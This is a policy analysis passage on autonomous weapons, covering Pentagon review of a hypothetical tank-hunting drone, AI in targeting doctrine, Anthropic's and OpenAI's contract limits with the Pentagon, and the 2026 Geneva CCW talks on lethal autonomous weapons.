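### A tank-hunting drone under review

Suppose the Army wants an explosive drone that can attack tanks despite jamming. In a difficult scenario from Just Security, reconnaissance spots a formation of tanks and a commander approves an attack on that formation, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive 20 minutes later.

If the drone can attack only a formation that is still together, it is semi-autonomous and does not need the senior review. The Army also wants it to search for the scattered tanks. According to Just Security, it is uncertain whether a semi-autonomous weapon may do that. A strict reading of the policy would forbid it, because the drone's camera recognises a model of tank and can't tell which tanks belonged to the original ten. On that reading, the search makes the drone autonomous. None of the exemptions from review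 applies, since the drone is lethal, attacks instead of defending, and has no link through which anyone could supervise it.

**May the Army develop it?** The Pentagon's heads of policy and of research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve. They check that the design allows appropriate judgment, keeps to limits of time and area, takes account of risks to anything that isn't a target, and has a test plan and a preliminary legal review. The area would probably cause the most argument. At 30 kilometres per hour, a tank covers 10 kilometres in 20 minutes, so the drones would have to search

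π × 10² ≈ 314 square kilometres

If that area holds ten enemy tanks and 200 farm vehicles, and the software finds every tank but mistakes 1 per cent of the farm vehicles for tanks, it will pick out 12 targets, of which two, or 17 per cent, are wrong. If the Army launches the drones from closer, so that they arrive in five minutes, the tanks can have moved only 2.5 kilometres. The area shrinks to about 20 square kilometres, which would hold 12 or 13 farm vehicles if they are evenly spread, and the share of wrong targets falls to about 1 per cent. The time limit reduces errors without any improvement in the software, because the smaller area contains fewer farm vehicles that it could mistake for tanks.

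**May the Army use it?** In a second review, the Pentagon's head of acquisition takes the place of the head of research. This time the requirements include completed tests against decoys and other countermeasures, trained operators, a finished legal review and a system to monitor the drone in service. The officials might approve it only for open country and flights of five minutes. Without a link, an operator cannot extend that time, so the drone has to end the attack after five minutes.

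If the Army later wants to use the same drone against supply trucks or in a town, the change in target or surroundings may be large enough to require both approvals again.

The review's questions are sensible, and officials answer them before anyone is under fire. But the three officials could lawfully accept the 17 per cent or reject the 1 per cent, and outsiders would have no published standard for calling either decision wrong. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 text expressly excluded the legal review from such waivers. The 2023 text drops that exception, although a separate paragraph still requires the armed services to conduct legal reviews.

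### Fewer people to check more projects

A review also needs people to carry it out. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports on an October audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates spending for Congress. The auditors surveyed officials from ten AI projects out of more than 300, some of them for identifying targets. Three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. The division that helps teach those principles had filled three of its ten posts.

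The audit covered only ten projects, several of them at an early stage and not all of them weapons, so it doesn't establish that anyone broke the directive. But the directive depends on the same kind of monitoring, and on consistency with the Pentagon's responsible AI strategy.

On 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo meant to speed up the use of weapons that shoot down drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that, under the memo, lawyers should finish reviewing such a weapon within ten days of receiving the necessary information, and commanders should count delay as a risk. The memo does not change the rules for using these weapons. Delay is a risk, as the deaths at Dhahran showed. A deadline helps if reviews are slow because files sit unread, but it can do harm if lawyers need the time to find out how a classifier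 performs in a town.

Two days later, Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the armed forces' scattered drone work together. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command should start operating by 1 October 2027.

### AI in the targeting doctrine

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved new targeting doctrine, the official guidance on how American forces choose what to attack. It did not publish the document, but Bloomberg reviewed it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries the Bloomberg report, quotes a new chapter in which the Pentagon expects a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The Pentagon adds that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous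 systems".

This is usually described as a move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. The size of the change depends on the action, and the quoted phrase covers both sending a camera drone to look at a suspicious truck and starting an attack. A mistake with the drone wastes some fuel, but if the software starts an attack by mistake, the officer watching it has to notice and stop it in time, which the Patriot crews failed to do.

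The same document also warns about over-reliance on AI output, acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas", and says that commanders remain responsible for following the law. According to NDTV, the document recognises a need for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide them.

Asked about the doctrine, the Pentagon said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This is consistent with the document, because the statement describes the present and the chapter describes a possible future. But Phalanx guns can select and shoot at missiles by themselves, so the statement is true only if such systems don't count as AI or their shots don't count as critical decisions. Doctrine also does not approve weapons, so a weapon that starts attacks under human monitoring would still be autonomous under the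 directive and would need senior approval unless an exemption applied.

Some experts told Bloomberg that AI could also check human targeting by comparing a proposed target with public maps and flagging anything odd for a person to examine. The doctrine appeared weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on a school beside a naval base in Minab, Iran, which killed an estimated 120 children. The report does not link AI to that strike. A map check might flag a school in such a place if the map showed it.

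CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. Otherwise, the tank-hunting drones could skip the senior review. If a program at headquarters picks the tanks and an officer approves its list unread, each drone attacks only targets that an operator "selected", so it counts as semi-autonomous even though software made all the important choices.

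### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon's classified networks under terms that prohibited their use for mass surveillance within the United States or for fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to change its contract accordingly, and Anthropic refused.

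The company gave two reasons for its limit on weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and the company insisted that humans should make the final decision to use force. The first reason would no longer apply if the models became reliable enough, which tests could check. The second would still apply even if a weapon's classifier were perfect, much as Asaro's objection would.

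Pentagon officials said they had no plans for either of the forbidden uses, but they objected to a private company deciding which lawful operations the armed forces could carry out. By their account, the dispute was more about who could forbid particular uses of Claude than about how the Pentagon would use it that year.

At the end of February, the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with up to six months for the Pentagon to phase them out. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage American systems. The Arms Control Association calls the Pentagon's actions unprecedented. Ending a contract over its terms is ordinary, but the label could also make Anthropic lose business with other companies that work for the Pentagon.

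Anthropic sued in March. Later that month, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public criticism. In April, a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. Both rulings applied only while the lawsuits continued, and neither court decided whether a supplier may restrict the military use of its product. In June, NDTV still described Anthropic as providing AI to the Pentagon's classified networks, including for operations in Iran.

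The June memorandum turned the Pentagon's position into wider policy. Agencies must ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which American forces depend, disable it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, they must also order the termination of contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that this includes termination "for convenience", which lets the government end a contract even when the supplier has not broken it. Agencies may grant exceptions for up to a year.

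*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the civil liberties group EPIC, says the memorandum pays only "lip service" to constitutional rights. The memorandum does forbid unlawful surveillance, but Anthropic's limit mattered mainly for surveillance that might be lawful.

### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. It accepted use for all lawful purposes and then published some of the agreement's wording. One clause bars the Pentagon from using OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons independently wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control.

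The clause is weaker than it looks because the customer's own policy sets its limit. Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate judgment, but not necessarily approval of each attack. If the three officials approve the tank-hunting drone, Pentagon policy doesn't require a human to control each of its attacks, so the clause doesn't forbid attacks without that control. OpenAI said that the contract referred to the policies in force when it was signed, so that a looser directive later would not loosen the contract. But the 2023 text already allows the officials to approve the drone.

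OpenAI put more weight on how it would deliver the models, which it said would run only in the cloud, with its own safety systems and cleared employees involved. A drone that has lost its link can't reach a model in the cloud, whatever the contract permits.

| | The tank-hunting drone, if officials approve it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's terms | Forbidden |
| OpenAI's clause on weapons | Probably allowed |
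| OpenAI's cloud-only delivery | Impossible while the link is down |
| "Any lawful use" | Allowed, if each use is lawful |

Cloud delivery does not prevent a model at headquarters from selecting targets and sending them to weapons before launch. It also lets the supplier withdraw the model, which is the kind of power the June memorandum directs agencies to remove.

### Government or supplier

The case for the government rests on accountability. Voters can remove a president, Congress can question a secretary of defense, and a court martial can try an officer, but none of them can do much about a company's acceptable-use policy. A supplier may also change owners or policy during a war. If companies can forbid autonomous attack, they can also forbid uses that most people would want, such as automatic defence of a barracks against a dozen missiles. Commanders would also have trouble keeping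 track of forbidden uses if a targeting system combined models from three suppliers, each with its own list.

These are good reasons to deny a company control over a weapon in action, but weaker reasons to deny it a say over what it sells. An engine maker specifies the temperature above which its engine may fail, and nobody thinks this usurps the government's authority. Anthropic's claim about reliability describes a limit of this kind, and the company has evidence about its models that the customer may lack. Its claim that humans should make the final decision is a view about how wars should be fought, and a software company has no special standing on that question. The company can still decline to sell its models for use without a human making that decision, and the government can buy from another supplier.

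"Any lawful use" is also a less demanding standard than it sounds, because no American statute or treaty bans autonomous weapons as such. The limits on them lie mostly in the general law of war and the directive. The Pentagon wrote the directive and applies it, and its officials can waive the senior review and rewrite the rest, so the directive can bind a drone and its crew more firmly than it binds the department. Launch companies answer to an outside regulator, the FAA. A similar check on the Pentagon would be valuable, but it doesn't have to come from a supplier.

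### What a contract can enforce

A contract restrains the buyer, and the supplier can mostly enforce it only after a breach. To enforce a ban on autonomous weapons, a supplier has to learn that the Pentagon has broken it, and the work takes place on classified networks where the supplier may see little. If it does find out, it can complain, sue or stop providing the service, but none of these would turn back a drone already sent to attack.

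The supplier could try to enforce the limit by training the model to refuse, but that works only if the model can recognise the forbidden use. A request to rank 40 vehicles by how likely they are to be tanks looks the same whether it comes from an analyst preparing a briefing or from a program that will attack the first five. Refusals could also conflict with the June memorandum, which forbids a company to hold the power to "prevent use". It is unclear whether that covers a refusal that the government knew about when it bought the model. A sensible reading would distinguish a refusal that the Pentagon has tested from a hidden switch controlled by the supplier. Commanders can plan around the tested refusal because it is a known property of the weapon, whereas a hidden switch is a danger in battle, especially if an enemy finds it.

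Definitions also cause trouble. A supplier's ban on "fully autonomous weapons" may not cover a drone that attacks by itself while an operator watches. The directive counts such a drone as autonomous, but a lawyer could argue that the word "fully" excludes it from the ban. The ban would almost certainly not cover an officer who approves a list of targets without reading it. A supplier that wants a limit to hold would do better to name the act it forbids, for example by stating that no output of the model may start an attack until a person has examined the target.

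Even if a supplier's term is clear and the Pentagon observes it, the term restrains the Pentagon only as long as it needs that supplier. If four companies forbid a use and a fifth, with a model nearly as good, allows it, the Pentagon can buy from the fifth, so the loosest limit on offer is the effective one. The memorandum calls for diverse suppliers and criticises dependence on single vendors. This makes sense for a military that must not lose a service in wartime, but it also weakens any one company's terms. Anthropic's refusal may have kept Claude out of some weapons, but it could not prevent the armed forces from having autonomous weapons.

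Congress could set a legal limit that applies to the Pentagon and all its suppliers, and neither a deputy secretary nor a new contract could override it unless the law allowed it. The Arms Control Association reports that a Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in 2026, but this is only an early step towards a law.

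## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Since 2014, governments have been meeting in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to discuss limits on autonomous weapons for all countries, whereas an act of Congress could limit only American weapons. In September 2026, an expert group of the convention's 128 member states agreed on a text about these weapons and how people should control them. The text is not a treaty. In November, the members gave themselves two more years to develop an instrument and left open whether it will be legally binding.

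### A convention that works by consensus

States adopted the convention in 1980 to deal with conventional weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or have indiscriminate effects, as the expert group's chair explains in the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. Separate protocols cover particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A binding agreement on autonomous weapons would probably become another protocol.

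The members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. At the Review Conference of December 2021, most members wanted to negotiate new rules. Human Rights Watch reported at the time that Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for blocking this. The United States suggested working on a voluntary code of conduct instead, but the idea got little support. The conference settled for ten more days of talks in 2022.

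States that wanted to ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions negotiated separate treaties outside the convention, and Human Rights Watch pointed to these as a model. But neither Russia nor the United States has joined either treaty. The consensus rule keeps the major military powers in the process, but it also lets each of them block any wording.

The expert group has sometimes reached agreement under this rule. In May 2023 it concluded that states should limit the types of targets such weapons can engage and the duration and scope of their operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*. Later that year the members asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding in advance whether the instrument would be binding. The group had three years to do this and met formally for ten days each year.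 Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, wrote a draft, known as the rolling text, and revised it as the talks went on.

### Which weapons the text covers

The December 2025 draft of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) described a lethal autonomous weapons system (LAWS) as a weapon that can find, choose and attack targets without an operator taking part in those steps. A weapon could fit this description even if a human had set the parameters of its targets, or if it destroyed only objects.

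States argued about the characterisation, which became paragraph 25, until the last day. On the evening of 4 September, shortly before the group adopted its report, in den Bosch stated for the record how the group had understood the paragraph. According to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, he said that "what matters is what a system is capable of doing", not its purpose or primary function. The group had considered and rejected proposals based on purpose.

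This differs from the American directive, under which a weapon's category depends partly on how its owner intends to use it. The Geneva text would apparently still cover a drone that can carry out a whole attack by itself, even if its owner's procedures require a person to approve each attack.

The chair also explained the phrase "specific group of targets", which means almost the same as it does in the American directive. People must have determined the group themselves, and a weapon that picks its own targets from a category still falls within the characterisation.

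In another United Nations transcript, one delegation objected to a reference to the moment of engagement. It argued that the text should depend on who determined the target, not on exactly when the attack followed. The distinction matters for a drone that loses contact with its operator in the last kilometre, because a person has chosen the truck it is flying towards but nobody can confirm that choice when it strikes.

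### The limits in the December draft

States never adopted the December 2025 draft as it stood. It began with a warning that nothing had reached consensus until everything had, and it mostly used "should", the language of recommendation, for its measures on human control. Under these measures, states should

- keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations;
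- limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks the weapon can make by itself;
- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters without a human, including through machine learning during the mission;
- ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself;
- restrict the weapon to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

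The rule on mission parameters is much like a fixed limit on a spacecraft, because the machine may choose its actions but not change its orders. But like the American rule on time and area, it doesn't restrict how broad those orders can be.

The measure on deactivation would not guarantee that anybody could recall the weapon. The draft joined the measure's two halves with "and/or", so a timer that destroys the weapon after six hours could satisfy it. Such a timer would stop a jammed drone from circling indefinitely, but it wouldn't protect people who surrender before the six hours are up.

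### What operational limits do to the number of errors

Suppose a weapon searches 10 square kilometres with 20 civilian vehicles in each, and its software mistakes 1 per cent of them for army trucks. If it attacks everything it takes for an army truck, then

expected errors = area × vehicles per km² × error rate = 10 × 20 × 0.01 = 2

The figures are invented, but the relationship holds generally. As with the tank-hunting drones, halving the area halves the expected errors without changing the software. Duration matters because traffic moves. If a new set of 200 vehicles replaces the old one every half hour, a two-hour search encounters 800 vehicles and produces 8 errors on average.

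A limit on the number of attacks works differently. The table gives the expected errors if the army trucks have already left, which would make every attack a mistake.

| Area searched | Civilian vehicles | No limit on attacks | At most three attacks | At most one attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km² | 20 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| 10 km² | 200 | 2 | 1.8 | 0.87 |
| 50 km² | 1,000 | 10 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

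The last column is the chance that the software misidentifies at least one vehicle. For 10 square kilometres it is

1 − (1 − 0.01)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

The two columns with limits on attacks assume that the errors are independent, meaning that one mistake doesn't make another more likely. The average without a limit doesn't need this assumption, but the same average can result from very different risks. Suppose the software works perfectly on 99 missions in 100, and on the other mission low sunlight makes every vehicle look like an army truck. The average is still 2 errors per mission, but all 200 errors happen on that one mission. A limit of three attacks would reduce the average to 0.03, compared with 1.8 if the errors were independent. The limit is therefore most valuable when many errors have a common cause, as they may have had when radar interference produced false missile tracks for the Patriot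 batteries.

A limit on each weapon does not restrict the number of weapons. If a commander launches 50 drones that may each attack once, the drones can make 50 attacks in total. The draft's proposed limit on the scale of the whole operation would cover this case.

Limits on area also make a weapon less useful militarily. If five army trucks are spread evenly over the 10 square kilometres and the weapon recognises them all, it attacks seven vehicles on average, two of them wrongly. Searching only 1 square kilometre reduces the average to 0.2 wrongful attacks and 0.5 attacks on army trucks, so 29 per cent of attacks are still mistakes. A smaller area lowers that proportion only if the commander knows roughly where the army trucks are.

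The same arithmetic shows why the word "significantly" in the rule on mission parameters is hard to apply. If the weapon extends its search by 2 square kilometres to follow a truck, it adds 0.4 expected errors. In his revised September draft, in den Bosch used "material" because he thought words such as "substantially" were too ambiguous. But it is still unclear whether an extra 2 square kilometres would be a material change.

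### What disappeared before the final report

UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists two drafts of the group's report, from 7 July and 3 September, before the final version. The group finished in the early hours of 5 September, after in den Bosch "stopped the clock" so the meeting would officially still be on the 4th. The text was not yet public when the Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement that Saturday, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

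| Provision in a draft | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Restrict the weapons to military objects (December 2025) | Gone from the July draft |
| Do not make or transfer weapons that cannot comply with IHL (December 2025) | Removed by the chair on 3 September |
| Give due regard to ethical considerations (December 2025) | Absent from the final report |
| Apply the rules to design and development as well as use (December 2025) | References to design and development absent from the final report |
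| Ensure that the weapons are predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable (July 2026) | These terms absent from the final report |

The last three rows rely on an account by Human Rights Watch, which blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States" for insisting on changes to widely supported provisions. Austria complained more diplomatically that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

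Countries also disagreed about how broadly the final report should refer to international law. Human Rights Watch objects that the report refers only to international humanitarian law (IHL), where earlier drafts referred to international law as a whole. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript, records the debate. The United States had proposed narrower wording, which Canada supported and Britain thought would cover all the relevant obligations. Israel wanted to refer directly to IHL because a broader phrase might bring in obligations from other areas of law. Bangladesh and Panama wanted the broader phrase because other law, such as human rights law, can also apply in war. In den Bosch later described the result as covering "international law applicable in armed conflict", which is wider than IHL alone.

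He said he had removed the paragraph on manufacture and transfer because some states rejected "shall" as sounding like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened existing obligations. He left the matter for possible future negotiations, according to the United Nations transcript of 3 September. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion.

Another dispute concerned a limit on the number of attacks, which had dropped out of the chair's suggestions during the final week. Portugal, Ireland, Egypt and the ICRC asked him to restore it. Human Rights Watch does not mention it among the things lost from the final report. Limits on target types, duration and scope were easier to agree on because the group had already accepted them in 2023.

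States changed the phrase "human judgement and control" in earlier drafts to "control and human judgment". Israel argued that the old phrase suggested continuous human control over the weapon, when people might instead exercise judgment through its design, its operating limits and the decision to activate it. Britain preferred the new phrase because some mechanisms of control are not human. In *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch had urged states to attach "human" to both words. Greece accepted the new order because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

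The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* includes In den Bosch's presentation of the final report to the members. He said states agreed that control and human judgment are necessary to ensure compliance with the law, and specified how people exercise them and which measures are relevant. Canada had argued that the measures should vary with the circumstances and were not obligations that all applied together. The ICRC thought every weapon needed all of them, although the details could differ. The disagreement affects the calculation above, because a state that chooses among the measures could limit the duration and leave the number of attacks unlimited.

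### The ICRC's two additions

The ICRC considered the July draft a good enough basis for negotiations but wanted a treaty to go further. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it proposed two additions.

One would ban weapons triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. Because the ban depends on what the weapon searches for, a drone that searches for human shapes would be illegal, but the Harpy, which searches for radars, would not be, even though it may kill their crews. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which weapons that target people would not seriously endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also worries about police forces and criminals acquiring them.

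A soldier who is still fighting is a lawful target, so the ban would forbid some lawful attacks. It would also protect a soldier on foot more than one inside a tank. There is some justification for this difference, because a tank is easier to recognise and a crew that surrenders can climb out and move away from it, while a soldier on foot still fits the target profile after surrendering.

The other addition would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets only because of their location or what an army does, or intends to do, with them. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to civilian service. Even perfect recognition of the bus by software would not solve the problem, because somebody has to know what the bus is being used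 for at the time of the attack.

The restriction would matter in Ukraine, where drones hunt supply trucks far behind the front. A purpose-built army truck would probably count as military by nature, but a commercial truck carrying shells is a target only because of its use. An army could therefore protect its ammunition from autonomous weapons by moving it in commercial trucks, although people could still approve attacks on them. This might also put commercial drivers at greater risk of attack.

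Human Rights Watch, which also wanted the ban on targeting people, mentions neither addition in its account of the final report. The ICRC warned that without such additions the text might only restate existing law.

### States that prefer existing law

Russia told the other members in September that international humanitarian law already applies fully to autonomous weapons, and that it saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions. It thought the weapons could reduce the harm done in war and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. The United States also argues that existing law is sufficient. Since 2019 it has relied on principles it helped draft, which hold that humans cannot delegate responsibility to machines, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*.

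Türkiye, where STM makes the Kargu-2, gave its interpretation of the report hours before the group adopted it. It said that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard, and that "must" only reflects obligations a state already has. This matters because Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains many of the detailed rules on attacks. Türkiye also said that paragraph 36(d) does not prevent a weapon from acting autonomously within mission parameters a human authorised beforehand, including to navigate and protect itself. It rejected constant direct control and did not want the group's work to become a step towards a binding treaty.

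Singapore objected to a proposal under which people would have kept the ability to act on their judgment throughout a weapon's operation. An air-defence crew may have only seconds, too little time to intervene meaningfully. The ICRC partly agreed, since it holds that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, not necessarily the weapon itself. A crew that can't judge each missile may still control the effects by choosing when and where to switch the system on.

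The case for relying on existing law is strong for a weapon that plainly cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, because using it is already illegal, but weaker for limits on time and area. With the figures used earlier, a search of 10 square kilometres would produce 2 errors on average and a search of 500 would produce 100, yet IHL sets no maximum area. Austria warned that countries would interpret the law differently. But the measures in the drafts would not have settled the limits either, because they set no maximum number of hours or square kilometres, as the ICRC acknowledged. It thought the measures reflected what armed forces already do. The ICRC's two additions would have changed the law more than the operational limits that took up much of the debate.

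### The Review Conference of November 2026

Support for negotiations had grown quickly. Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, counted 42 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 by August 2026, and the number reached 76 after the September session. Seventy of the 76 were members of the convention, about 55 per cent of its membership. That would be enough to win a majority vote, but the convention decides by consensus.

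The UN General Assembly decides by vote and includes states outside the convention. In October 2026, according to the ICRC, 163 states backed a resolution in its disarmament committee, the First Committee, calling for the negotiation of an instrument. The number is much larger probably because such a vote commits a government to so little. The Assembly's resolutions are not binding, and its earlier ones accommodated both sides. In resolution 80/57, for example, the Assembly reaffirmed that states must not use weapons that cannot comply with IHL, but also recognised that new technologies could help to protect civilians in some circumstances.

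The Review Conference opened on 16 November and ended in the early hours of 21 November. Campaigners wanted members to negotiate a protocol within a year (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed opening negotiations on a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). Most countries supported binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them. The conference chose the word "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate", its president said in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

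Under the new mandate, the expert group has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form. This goes further than the previous mandate, which covered only elements of an instrument, and further than Russia wanted in September, when it said the group should remain a forum for discussions. But the group could still recommend a voluntary code, and the mandate places no new restriction on any weapon.

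Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that the path to a binding instrument was still open, according to A News. She acknowledged that the UN secretary-general had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Austria had warned in September that more deliberation would not settle the remaining disagreements, which are mostly about what governments want rather than facts that experts could establish.

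In 2028 any one of the 128 members will still be able to block a binding protocol. If one does, the states that want a protocol could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as was done for landmines, but they would have to decide whether it is worth having without Russia and the United States.
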